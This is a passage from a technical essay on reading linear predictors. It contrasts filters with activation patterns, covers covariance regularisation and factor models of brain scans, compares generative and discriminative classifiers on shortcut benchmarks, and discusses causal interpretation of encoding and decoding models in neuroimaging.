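The graphical lasso assumes that most entries of the inverse covariance Θ are zero. For Gaussian inputs, a zero entry means that two inputs are independent once we know all the others. The method chooses Θ to maximise

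log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − τ·Σ|Θ_ij|

where det is the determinant, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the last sum runs over all pairs of different inputs. The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the sample under a Gaussian model, and the third pushes entries to zero. The usual algorithm goes through the inputs in turn. For each one it solves a lasso regression on all the others, updates the corresponding row and column, and repeats until the estimates settle.

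The filter is w = Θa, so w_j is the sum of Θ_jk·a_k over all inputs k. An input that doesn't carry the target can therefore have a nonzero weight only if Θ links it directly to an input that does. This makes suppressors easier to trace, but it doesn't remove them. With two inputs, the method moves the estimated covariance towards zero by τ. At τ = 0.1, the covariance in the example changes from −0.30 to −0.20, and the ratio of the weights falls from 2 to 1.33. If we also use −0.20 in Σ to compute the pattern of the best filter, we get (2.87, 0.10), which again wrongly gives the suppressor a nonzero value.

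The assumption fails when one disturbance reaches every input. In the example with 1,000 equally correlated inputs, all 499,500 off-diagonal entries of Θ are about −0.0012, compared with 1.25 on the diagonal. Together, these small entries cancel the disturbance. Even given the exact covariance, the graphical lasso would keep all of them if τ were below 0.2. At 0.2 or above, it would set them all to zero and no longer cancel the disturbance.

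*Robust Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation and its Application* (2025) describes replacing S with a sparse estimate as a common way to use discriminant analysis when S has no inverse. For data with too many extreme values for a Gaussian model, the paper starts from a spatial-sign covariance, which uses the direction of each sample's deviation from the centre but not its length, so outliers count no more than other samples. The resulting estimate may give a good filter, but multiplying it by the filter would not give the covariances that make up a pattern.

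Shen and Dong fit the inverse covariance matrix for classification. They write it as LLᵀ + σ²I, where L has 20 columns, which reduces the unknowns for 500 inputs from 125,250 to about 10,000. If the class difference is spread over many inputs and the data look roughly Gaussian, their method maximises the Gaussian likelihood. Otherwise it sets σ² to zero and minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the predicted class probabilities match the true classes. In a simulation where only one of 500 inputs carried the class, their method's error rate was 8.8%, compared with 15.4% for Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. On the Brazilian business descriptions it was 5.5%.

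After cross-entropy training, the pattern has to be computed from the data, because the fitted matrix is not a useful estimate of the inverse covariance. Shen and Dong note that many different matrices can give the same class probabilities. With σ² = 0 and more than 20 inputs, the matrix also has no inverse, so a covariance cannot be recovered from it.

### Keeping the leading principal components

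Principal component analysis replaces the inputs with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, ordered by variance. The weights are the eigenvectors of S. An analyst can keep the first K components and fit the predictor to them, which avoids dividing by small, badly estimated eigenvalues. This assumes that the discarded components don't matter for prediction.

In the two-input example, the first component is proportional to x₁ − 0.095x₂ and accounts for 96% of the total variance, so a 95% threshold would keep only this component. Using it alone gives an error rate of 7.4%, worse than using x₁ alone, because the weight on x₂ now has the wrong sign and adds noise. A 99% threshold, which Shen and Dong used for the three datasets with the most inputs, would keep both components and recover the best filter.

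Truncation also changes the pattern. With one component, the filter is an eigenvector of Σ, so Σw is a multiple of w and the two maps are identical. This happens for any data, so the agreement is not evidence that the weights are safe to read. With K components and least squares, the pattern is the covariance of the inputs with the target, minus its part in the discarded directions. The map may therefore miss places where the target appears and show false entries, like the −0.095 for x₂.

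Truncation does little harm when the kept components contain the signal. In an unlabelled version of their 64-channel simulation, Haufe and colleagues kept ten components before extracting the factors, and the patterns still closely resembled the true one. However, that simulation had 1,000 samples, and *Principal Component Analysis When n < p* (2025) cautions that components can mislead when inputs outnumber samples, because they are computed from the same unreliable covariance matrix.

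### A factor model of the noise

Mauri and colleagues assume that a small number of latent factors produce the correlations in the noise. Their model is

x = a·y + Vz + ε

where z contains K independent factors with a variance of 1, the columns of V are their patterns, and ε is noise that is independent across inputs. (We again measure all variables from their averages.) If Δ is the diagonal table of the variances of ε, the noise covariance is

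C = VVᵀ + Δ

For 4,096 inputs and 20 factors, V and Δ have about 86,000 entries, compared with 8.4 million unknowns in an unrestricted table.

Training starts with the pattern, which comes from regressing each input on the known target. C drops out of this calculation, so the estimated pattern is the same whatever the noise model. Subtracting a·y from each training sample leaves its noise vector η. The factors behind η are unknown, so Mauri and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the factors and estimating V and Δ. Given the current V and Δ, the first step computes

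G = (I + VᵀΔ⁻¹V)⁻¹ and m = GVᵀΔ⁻¹η

where m is the expected value of the factors for that sample and G is their remaining uncertainty. The second step updates V by regressing the noise vectors on these expected factors, with an allowance for the uncertainty:

V ← (Σηmᵀ)(Σ(mmᵀ + G))⁻¹

In this formula, Σ means a sum over the training samples. The step then sets each entry of Δ to the variance that the factors leave unexplained in that input:

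Δ ← diag(average of ηηᵀ − V · average of mηᵀ)

The algorithm starts from random values in V and stops when the likelihood barely improves.

The filter still requires C⁻¹, but the Woodbury identity reduces the work to inverting a table with K rows and columns:

C⁻¹ = Δ⁻¹ − Δ⁻¹VGVᵀΔ⁻¹

The filter is therefore

w = Δ⁻¹a − Δ⁻¹VG(VᵀΔ⁻¹a)

The first term is the filter we would use if the noise were independent, and the second subtracts the estimated contribution of the shared factors. In the two-input example, we can write C with a single factor, using V = (1, −0.3) and variances of 0.02 and 0.06 in Δ. The first term is then (75, 0), G is 1/52.5, and the second term is (71.4, −7.1). Subtracting gives (3.6, 7.1), the same filter as before. All of the weight on x₂ comes from the second term, the noise correction, because x₂ doesn't carry the target. Inputs that do carry the target get a contribution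 from both terms, so the formula doesn't separate their evidence for the target from the noise correction.

Both the factor model and principal component truncation single out a few strong directions. Truncation restricts the search for the target to those directions, whereas the factor model treats them as noise and gives them less weight. Δ keeps all the other directions available to the factor model's filter.

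The main choice is K, the number of factors. With too few, the model treats shared noise as independent and fails to cancel it, and with too many, it fits chance variation in the sample. When Mauri and colleagues predicted age from brain scans, the best K on separate validation data rose from 20 for 100 people to 367 for 2,600 and 3,333 for 7,800. Assuming few factors was thus mainly a way to cope with small samples. Changing K changed the filter but not the pattern. The strongest direction in the noise model was the overall brightness of the image, and the second was a gradual change in brightness across the scan, caused by the scanner. Both affect the filter through C⁻¹, although neither is related to ageing.

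The columns of V are not explanations in themselves, because rotating the factors gives a different V with exactly the same C.

### Which covariance to use for which purpose

Regularisation therefore belongs in the filter, at whatever strength predicts best on held-out data. The pattern of a known target is the covariance of each input with that target, without shrinkage. To describe a predictor's output, the analyst can average x_j·ŷ over samples not used in training, again without shrinking Σ.

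A pattern estimated from a small sample may still be too noisy to interpret. Shrinking the pattern's entries is then safer than shrinking the covariance, because it can't mix the filter's weights into the map. Haufe and colleagues tried a lasso penalty on the pattern in their simulation. With 1,000 samples, the penalised patterns were slightly but not significantly less accurate than the unpenalised ones. With fewer samples, they were more accurate.

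Unlabelled data can greatly improve the filter, because estimating Σ requires only inputs. With 4,096 independent inputs and a known pattern, a filter based on 8,192 samples is 45 degrees off, as we saw earlier, but one based on 100,000 unlabelled samples is only about 12 degrees off. We then need labels only to estimate the 4,096 entries of the pattern. The unlabelled data can even contain a different proportion of patients, since that changes the variance of the target and so affects only the length of Σ⁻¹a. But the noise must be the same, so scans from a hospital with different equipment could make the filter worse. Mauri and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their factor model, in which the EM algorithm would also infer the missing targets.

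More unlabelled data reduce only the sampling error in the pattern of a prediction. They can't remove false entries caused by noise left in the predictor's output.

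## Using one generative model to predict and to explain

A pattern computed from a prediction can contain the noise left in that prediction. An analyst can avoid this by fitting a generative model, p(x|y), using it to explain, and inverting it with Bayes' rule to predict. The analyst then estimates the pattern from the known target and derives the filter from the pattern and the noise model. However, errors in modeling the inputs can cause errors in the predictions.

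### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan analyzed this tradeoff for two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, at least when the inputs are binary or are Gaussian with the same variances in both classes. Naive Bayes computes its weights from the distribution of each input within each class, while logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the training labels.

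With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best of all weighted sums, including the one naive Bayes uses. (The proof assumes a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of errors directly.) In the example with two Gaussian classes, naive Bayes ignores x₂, so its error rate levels off at 6.9%, whereas logistic regression's error rate approaches 1.0%.

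But naive Bayes can reach its own limit much sooner. Logistic regression needs a number of samples roughly proportional to p, the number of inputs. For naive Bayes, the chance that any one estimated mean or frequency is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of samples, so samples proportional to log p are enough to make all the estimates accurate at once. Small errors in every term can still add up, but if a fixed share of the inputs differ clearly between the classes, the weighted sum also grows with p, and few cases lie close enough to the threshold for the errors to change their predicted class. Going from 1,000 inputs to a million then doubles the number of samples naive Bayes needs, but multiplies the number for logistic regression by roughly 1,000.

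A rule of this kind can predict poorly when the classes don't differ clearly. In the earlier example with 70,500 inputs and 200 samples, the class difference was spread so thinly across the inputs that such a rule misclassified 42% of cases.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes tended to do better with few samples, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it with more. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may have had too few samples for logistic regression to catch up. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington questioned how reliable these two regimes are, based on their own experiments and simulations.

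Naive Bayes can learn from few cases because it assumes independent inputs, and a generative model without that assumption may need more. Ng and Jordan point to Bradley Efron's 1975 comparison of logistic regression with discriminant analysis that estimates a full covariance matrix. This generative method had only a modest advantage, even though Efron assumed truly Gaussian classes. It also can't learn from a handful of cases, because the estimated matrix then has no inverse.

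Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison on nine text-classification datasets with transformers, the networks behind current language models. They trained every model from scratch, using training sets that ranged from 128 examples to the full dataset. The discriminative model read a text and output a label. One of the generative models learned to predict a text word by word after seeing its label, and classified a new text by trying each label in front of it and choosing the best fit. With 12 layers, this generative model did better than the discriminative one when examples were scarce, but its lead shrank as the data grew. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on small samples, and only the discriminative model improved with more data. A generative model may need a certain size before it describes texts well enough to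 be useful for classifying them.

### Inverting a model of the whole scan

The factor model of Mauri and colleagues covers the range between naive Bayes, which has no factors, and a full covariance table. With the average scan m written out and all the noise collected in η, the model is

x = m + a·y + η

where y is the person's age measured from the average age. For a target coded as 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

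p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + w₀)), with w = C⁻¹a

The constant w₀ depends on m, a, C and how common each class is. Logistic regression has the same formula, but it fits w directly to the labels, while here w follows from the description of the scans. For a continuous target such as age, and with all values equally probable in advance, the estimate is

ŷ = w·(x − m) / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

and its variance is 1/(aᵀC⁻¹a), so the model also provides a margin of error.

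In the two-input example, we earlier estimated noise of −1.2 in x₁ for the case (−0.3, 0.6). If we treat the target as a number, the formula gives ŷ = 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and the same split between signal and noise:

(−0.3, 0.6) = 0.6 × (1.5, 0) + (−1.2, 0.6)

This split is easier to follow than the weights (1, 2), although both give the same estimate. Mauri and colleagues similarly point out that their filter separates signal from noise in a single sum, which gives the answer but hides the reasoning.

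### Age and gender from UK Biobank scans

To find out how much accuracy they lost by using this model, Mauri and colleagues predicted age and gender from the scans of healthy people aged 44 to 82. They drew training sets of 100 to 7,800 people from a pool of 26,127, repeating the draw ten times for sizes up to 1,000 and three times for larger ones. They tested every model on the same 1,000 people and used a separate group of 500 to tune the settings.

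The main competitors were two discriminative methods. RVoxM is a linear method that favours sparse and spatially smooth weights. SFCN is a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images. It had the best published result for predicting brain age that Mauri and colleagues knew of.

When predicting age, the generative model generally had the smallest average error with up to 2,600 training subjects, and the neural network did better beyond that. When predicting gender, both linear methods clearly beat the network. Mauri and colleagues had to rebuild the network's training procedure from its published description, and they couldn't always match the reported accuracy, especially for gender and for age with very large training sets. A better-tuned network might overtake the generative model with fewer training subjects.

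The errors in predicted age reflect a tradeoff between bias and variance. The generative model generally had the largest bias of the three methods, but its predictions varied less from one training set to another. Above 2,600 subjects, the network's predictions were about as stable, so its lower bias made it more accurate. The generative model's bias couldn't fall much further because real scans are not exactly linear and Gaussian.

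Even with a crossing point of 2,600, the generative model has many uses. Mauri and colleagues note that datasets collected to study one disease typically have at most 1,000 to 3,000 people. They expect only about 200 of the 100,000 people UK Biobank planned to scan to have multiple sclerosis.

The model was also quick to train on small samples:

| Training subjects | Generative model | RVoxM | Neural network |
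|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 minutes | 92 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 minutes | 129 minutes | 34 hours |
| 2,600 | 3 hours | 127 minutes | 76 hours |
| 7,800 | 69 hours | 21 hours | 102 hours |

The network ran on a graphics processor with full-resolution scans, while the linear methods ran on an ordinary processor with coarser scans. With large samples, the generative model needs thousands of factors to describe the noise, which slows it down.

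Mauri and colleagues also tested a more flexible generative model, a variational autoencoder, which uses a neural network to turn latent factors into images. It predicted age less accurately than the linear model at every training-set size from 100 to 400 subjects. Its bias was also much larger, which they attribute to the approximations needed to invert the model. The linear model needs no such approximations because its inverse is an exact formula.

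### Stable patterns and changing filters

The generative model's patterns looked much the same at every training size and showed known effects of ageing, such as a thinner cortex and larger ventricles. Its filters changed with the training size, as did the corresponding maps from RVoxM and the neural network, which also differed from one another. This comparison is visual, but the theory predicts the result. Fitting the pattern requires estimating only an average and a slope in each voxel, while the filter also depends on C, whose number of factors grows with the sample.

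Using a single generative model therefore does not remove the difference between filter and pattern, so checking the predictions still requires looking at the noise model as well as the pattern.

Mauri and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Varol and colleagues, that forces the two maps to be identical. They object that requiring the shared map to predict well biases it as a description of the data. In the two-input example, any shared map with a nonzero weight on x₂ would wrongly show x₂ as carrying the target, and one with a weight of zero would lose the improvement from 6.9% to 1.0%.

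### Counterfactual scans

The model can also show what a particular person's scan might look like at another age. Mauri and colleagues take the scan x and the person's real age y, and compute the noise that belongs to this scan:

η = x − m − a·y

They then put the scan back together with a different age y′. The result simplifies to

x′ = x + a·(y′ − y)

They used this to age a 47-year-old to 80, and to make an 80-year-old look 47. η holds everything that distinguishes the person from the average, and it stays unchanged. Such an image is called a counterfactual. In a diagnosis, it could show how a patient's brain might look without the disease, next to the actual scan.

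The linear version is also limited because adding 33 years changes every brain by the same image, 33a. To allow for faster change in old age, Mauri and colleagues added a term in y² and tested it on 562 people aged 20 to 86. The average error fell from 4.73 to 4.36 years. This version no longer has a single filter, so it predicts age by computing the probability of each of 20 age intervals and averaging the ages, weighted by those probabilities.

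Preparing the data can also remove part of what a counterfactual should show. Before fitting the model, Mauri and colleagues warped all the UK Biobank scans into a common shape, so much of the shrinkage that comes with age is missing from the artificial images.

### Deep generative classifiers and shortcuts

Neural networks can model p(x|y) for photographs and text, which are too complex for a single linear pattern. A deep generative classifier chooses the class that makes p(x|y)·p(y) largest. For images, researchers often use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to images. They add noise to a new image, have the model restore it once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest restoration error.

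Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are more robust than discriminative ones. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a discriminative model can classify most of its training cases correctly from the background, and then has little left to learn from them. A generative model has to model the bird as well as the background.

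They trained both kinds of model from scratch on five benchmarks. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments contain groups of cases in which a cue points to the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land, blond men, or harmless comments that mention a group of people often named in toxic ones. Camelyon17 tests models on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, and FMoW tests them on satellite images from later years and different regions. In the table below, the columns for hard cases show accuracy on the worst group or under the new conditions. The standard model is an ordinary discriminative classifier, and "best discriminative" is the best of four discriminative methods, three of them designed to resist shortcuts.

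| Benchmark | Ordinary cases, standard | Ordinary cases, generative | Hard cases, standard | Hard cases, best discriminative | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

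The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases of all five benchmarks, but their lead varied a lot. On CelebA, they beat a discriminative model trained on balanced classes by half a point. Their very large lead on Waterbirds came partly from using a network pretrained to compress images. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy rose on Camelyon17 and fell to 61.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, still far above 32.9%.

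Two checks support their explanation. First, making the discriminative image models larger did not close the gap. Second, they trained the same transformer on CivilComments in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it learned p(y|x), 35.4% when it also learned to model the text, and 61.4% when it learned p(x|y). Modelling the text therefore improved accuracy only when it was conditioned on the class.

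### When a wrong model of the inputs matters

Li and colleagues also compared discriminant analysis with logistic regression on artificial data. A core input equals the class, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A spurious input takes the value B or −B and agrees with the class 90% of the time. The other 1,024 inputs are noise. At σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the spurious input after as few as 16 training cases, while logistic regression relied on that input until it was trained on thousands of cases. At σ = 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases.

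The formula w ∝ C⁻¹a helps explain the reversal. Within each class, the spurious input has a mean of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B². Discriminant analysis treats this two-valued input as Gaussian, so the input changes the log odds of the class by 2 × 0.8/0.36 ≈ 4.4 instead of the correct log 9 ≈ 2.2. A typical core value changes the log odds by 2/σ², which is 89 at σ = 0.15 but only 5.6 at σ = 0.6. The exaggerated effect of the spurious input therefore hardly matters at σ = 0.15. At σ = 0.6, even with unlimited data, discriminant analysis would misclassify 37% of the cases in which the spurious input disagrees with the class, compared with 16% if the input changed the log odds by the correct amount.

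A similar error may have contributed to the opposite finding in text classification. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) began with similar artificial data and two networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). The discriminative network was more accurate than the generative one at every sample size, overall and on the worst group. As they added irrelevant inputs, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's dropped only slightly. But the generative network modeled each input as a single Gaussian, although the spurious input clusters around two values within each class. The result shows that a generative classifier can fail badly on shortcuts, but not how much a better model of the inputs would help.

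Kasa and colleagues then rewrote film reviews in two styles, so that most positive reviews sounded like Generation Z slang and most negative ones like Shakespeare. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, a generative classifier built on the language model GPT-2 and a discriminative one built on BERT were both about 90% accurate overall. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT was right about 27% of the time and GPT-2 almost never. The two models differ in design and earlier training, so Kasa and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence.

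Their last test used CivilComments, as Li and colleagues had done, and reached the opposite conclusion. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

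Only the version with the label before the text is a pure generative classifier. When the label comes after the text, the model learns p(x) and then p(y|x). This version did better at most sizes here, but Li and colleagues found no gain from it.

The 0% probably arose because the model labelled every comment as non-toxic, not because it used a shortcut. The smallest generative model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score, another measure of accuracy, of 0.833, which are exactly the scores this rule would produce. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 79.8%, lower than the rule would achieve, which suggests that it flagged comments much more readily. Flagging more comments raises accuracy on toxic comments, often the hardest group, whether or not the model has learned a better description of toxicity. The two studies may therefore disagree partly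 because their classifiers used different thresholds. Comparing models that flag the same share of comments would help to separate the effect of the threshold from that of a better description.

Robustness to shortcuts is also different from robustness to damaged inputs. In the 2025 study of transformers by Kasa and colleagues, the score of the 12-layer discriminative model fell by 10% when about 51% of the words were missing. The score of the generative model that reads word by word fell by the same amount when 38% were missing, and that of a text diffusion model when 54% were missing.

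### The cost of describing everything

Much of what a generative model learns has nothing to do with the target. If a language model needs 400 bits to encode a comment, knowing which of two classes the comment belongs to saves at most 1 bit on average, so nearly all of the training effort goes into wording that both classes share. Learning this wording may be worthwhile when labels are scarce, but it takes a larger model and can lead to overfitting. On Camelyon17, a generative classifier did better on images from a hospital not seen in training than a generative classifier 5.5 times its size.

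Prediction also takes a lot of computation. A word-by-word model has to read the text once for each label. For their two-class image tasks, Li and colleagues restored each image from 100 noise samples per class. FMoW has 62 classes, so at that rate a prediction takes more than 6,000 passes through the network. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "currently impractically high".

Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, report a time of 3.72 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. Their diffusion classifiers were also less accurate than the best discriminative ones. The best diffusion classifier classified 86.1% of chest X-rays correctly, compared with 91.6% for a standard convolutional network. The gap was smaller on skin lesions, at 94.8% against 95.9%. The test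 images came from the same collections as the training images, so these figures don't show whether the models relied on shortcuts.

### What a generated image explains

The artificial data of Li and colleagues show why a classifier can be robust without offering a good explanation. At σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis almost ignores the spurious input when predicting, but its pattern still has an entry of 0.8B for that input because the input differs between the classes. Likewise, an accurate generative model of waterbirds should produce pictures with water. These pictures describe the training data correctly, but they don't show whether the classifier relies on the water.

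Li and colleagues propose inspecting generated images as a check on the model. During training on CelebA, the image produced from one fixed starting point turned into a blond man, a rare combination in the data. They take this as a sign that the model began to link hair colour less strongly with gender. But they also caution that two models can classify identically and generate very different images. Suppose we mix p(x|y) for every class with the same unrelated distribution, in the same proportion. If the classes are equally common, this adds the same amount to each class's score, so every classification stays the same. The generated images, however, can come almost entirely from the unrelated distribution. Their own CelebA model reached 90% accuracy while its images still had obvious flaws.

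Favero and colleagues generate counterfactuals by partly covering a medical image with noise and having the model restore it as if it belonged to the other class. Subtracting one restored image from the other gives a map of the changes. In their examples, a malignant skin lesion changes colour, and signs of disease fade from the lungs. They present these maps as showing how the model decides, since it chooses the class with the smaller restoration error. The maps are less closely tied to the decision than this suggests, because they generate the images with a setting that multiplies the effect of the class by 8.5 at each step, but classify without it.

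The link between prediction and explanation is even weaker when a generative model produces counterfactual images for a separate classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that such an image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generative model's idea of a realistic image, or flaws in the search for the counterfactual. For auditing a classifier, it recommends an image that is close to the original and that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if a more realistic one exists.

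In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train a generative model to explain a classifier. The model learns to reproduce the data from two sets of latent factors, while making one set carry as much information as possible about the classifier's output. Changing the factors in that set then shows what the classifier responds to. The method uses the classifier's outputs, not the true labels, so it explains the classifier. The generative model keeps the altered inputs plausible, which matters because, they point out, a loan applicant gains nothing from learning that a negative number of late payments would have helped.

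In the two-input example, suppose the case (−0.3, 0.6) belongs to the positive class. Changing the class in the generative model gives the counterfactual (−3.3, 0.6), with x₂ unchanged because the class does not affect it. The counterfactual for the best classifier is the nearest point at which its output changes, (−0.48, 0.24), where x₂ has changed twice as much as x₁. An auditor who saw only the generative counterfactual would not discover that a fault in x₂ could reverse the decision.

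## Causal direction and unmeasured causes

Mauri and colleagues redraw a 47-year-old's scan as it might look at 80, using only the pattern, which is the average association between age and each voxel. That association supports the claim that the picture shows how 33 more years would change this brain only if the target (age) affects the inputs (voxel values), and not the other way round, and if nothing left out of the model affects both.

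Many uses of a model don't require a causal interpretation. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, point out that diagnosing Alzheimer's disease early from a brain scan requires only the probability of the disease given the scan. Choosing a treatment to slow the disease, such as brain stimulation, requires knowing what the intervention would do.

### Which variable is the cause

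Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a prediction causal if it runs from cause to effect and anticausal if it runs from effect to cause. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a particular digit produces the image. Diagnosing a disease from a brain scan is also anticausal. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) likens the scan's pixels to symptoms, such as the tremor in Parkinson's disease.

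The causal direction is not always obvious from the data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If a laboratory diagnoses a skin lesion from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the diagnosis, so the disease is the cause and the image is the effect. If a dermatologist labels the same lesion "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, an edit could change the label, so the image is the cause. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

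The causal direction determines which conditional probability describes a mechanism. In the first section's example, 10% of people had a disease, and a brain region was shrunken in 80% of patients and 20% of healthy people. A person with the shrunken region was ill with probability 31%. Now suppose a specialist clinic uses the same scanner, and half of its visitors are ill. The disease still shrinks the region in the same share of patients, so p(x|y) stays at 80% for patients and 20% for healthy people. But p(y|x) for a person with the shrunken region rises from 31% to 80%, because out of every 100 visitors, 40 ill people and 10 healthy people have the shrunken region.

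Now suppose the causal direction is reversed, and a stroke that damages a certain region causes a speech problem in 80% of cases. Of patients without that damage, 10% have the problem for other reasons. If 20 of 100 patients have the damage, so do 16 of the 24 with a speech problem, or 67%. At a hospital where 50 of 100 have the damage, the figure is 40 of 45, or 89%. This time p(y|x) is the same in both hospitals and p(x|y) differs, although speech depends on the brain in the same way. The value of p(x|y) at one hospital correctly describes its patients, but it depends on both the mechanism and how common the damage is there.

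Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism contains no information about the distribution of its cause. For anticausal prediction, they therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first and inverting it with Bayes' rule, as Mauri and colleagues do. The same assumption implies that when the inputs are the cause, additional unlabelled inputs provide no information about p(y|x). Because radiologists draw tumour outlines from the image, Castro and colleagues conclude that unlabelled scans are unlikely to fundamentally help a model learn to outline tumours, though they may still make an imperfect model more stable.

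Real inputs often include both causes and effects of the variable being predicted. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives the example of predicting a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and diagnostic tests, which are effects. In a single pattern for such data, the entries for causes have a different meaning from the entries for effects.

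### Rules for reading the two models

Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions each model supports. They distinguished stimulus-based experiments, in which the target comes before the brain activity, from response-based ones, in which it comes after. An input is relevant for encoding if it is statistically dependent on the target. It is relevant for decoding if removing it while keeping the others would worsen the best possible classifier. For jointly Gaussian variables, the first condition amounts to a nonzero entry in the pattern, and the second to a nonzero weight in the filter.

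| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Stimulus-based: the input is | Response-based: the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | not tested | an effect of the stimulus | possibly a cause of the response |
| no | not tested | not an effect | not a cause |
| not tested | yes or no | undetermined | undetermined |
| yes | yes | an effect, direct or indirect | possibly a cause |
| yes | no | an indirect effect | not a direct cause |
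| no | yes | not an effect, but useful context | not a cause, but useful context |
| no | no | neither an effect nor context | neither a cause nor context |

We can't draw conclusions about any single input from the filter alone. An input may be relevant for decoding only as a suppressor, which Weichwald and colleagues describe as providing "brain state context". The stimulus may also affect an input that is irrelevant for decoding. For example, if the stimulus changes x₁ and x₁ changes x₂, then x₂ adds nothing once we know x₁.

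The pattern alone is conclusive about effects only in the stimulus-based case, because the experimenter can randomise the stimulus, which rules out a hidden common cause. The experimenter cannot randomise a response, so a hidden common cause remains possible. For example, if one region drives both a movement and a second region, the second region's activity will be associated with the movement without contributing to it.

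Combining the two models helps most when they disagree. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a published claim that the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity would be associated with memory, but not once we know hippocampal activity. Finding this would show that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory. It would not confirm the claim, because the same result would appear if the hippocampus drove both memory and amygdala activity.

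Weichwald and colleagues also applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 men who saw a cue either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The inputs were alpha rhythm strengths in six components of the recording. All six were relevant for encoding, so they all responded to the cue. Only two, from sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant for decoding. They conclude that at least one of these two responded directly, and that the other four responded only indirectly.

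The conclusion about the four components depends on the classifiers detecting no contribution from them. The classifiers were right in about 69% of trials on average, so they could have missed a small contribution. One of the four, apparently from below the cortex, had a p-value of 0.126, and the cutoff for irrelevance was 0.10. "Direct" means direct relative to the six components, since the cue may have acted through areas that none of them represents.

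All the rules assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because two influences happen to cancel. An earlier example shows what this excludes. The target appeared with strength 1 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂, both noise variances were 1, the noise correlation was 0.5, and the best weight on x₂ was zero. The target may affect x₁, which in turn affects x₂ through

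x₂ = 0.5x₁ + noise

with a noise variance of 0.75. Or the target may affect both inputs directly, while a shared disturbance has exactly the strength that makes x₂ redundant. The two mechanisms produce identical data. The rules select the first, since the second requires a coincidence. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exact coincidences of this kind are unlikely, but in a small sample a near-coincidence looks the same as an exact one.

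### When the pattern misplaces the cause

So far the pattern has been the safer map to read. When the inputs cause the target, this can reverse. Suppose damage to two brain regions has a variance of 1 in each and a correlation of 0.8, because the same artery supplies both. Only the first region matters for a certain ability:

y = x₁ + noise

The inputs' covariances with the target are then (1, 0.8), so the pattern marks both regions. The least-squares filter is (1, 0), which matches the mechanism.

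Researchers who infer the function of brain regions from strokes usually test each voxel separately for an association between damage and a deficit. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, found that this method puts functions in the wrong place, because natural damage is correlated across the brain in complex ways. They argue that only a multivariate analysis, which considers many voxels together, can solve this. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argues that the main reason such an analysis is necessary is the structure of the lesions, rather than the spread of brain functions over networks.

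*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested this with simulated deficits, for which the researchers had set each region's contribution in advance. Even when a single region determined the deficit, the methods that test regions separately attributed substantial contributions to several others, most strongly where the lesions overlapped most. The multivariate methods made smaller errors, and when two regions were responsible, they misplaced neither region.

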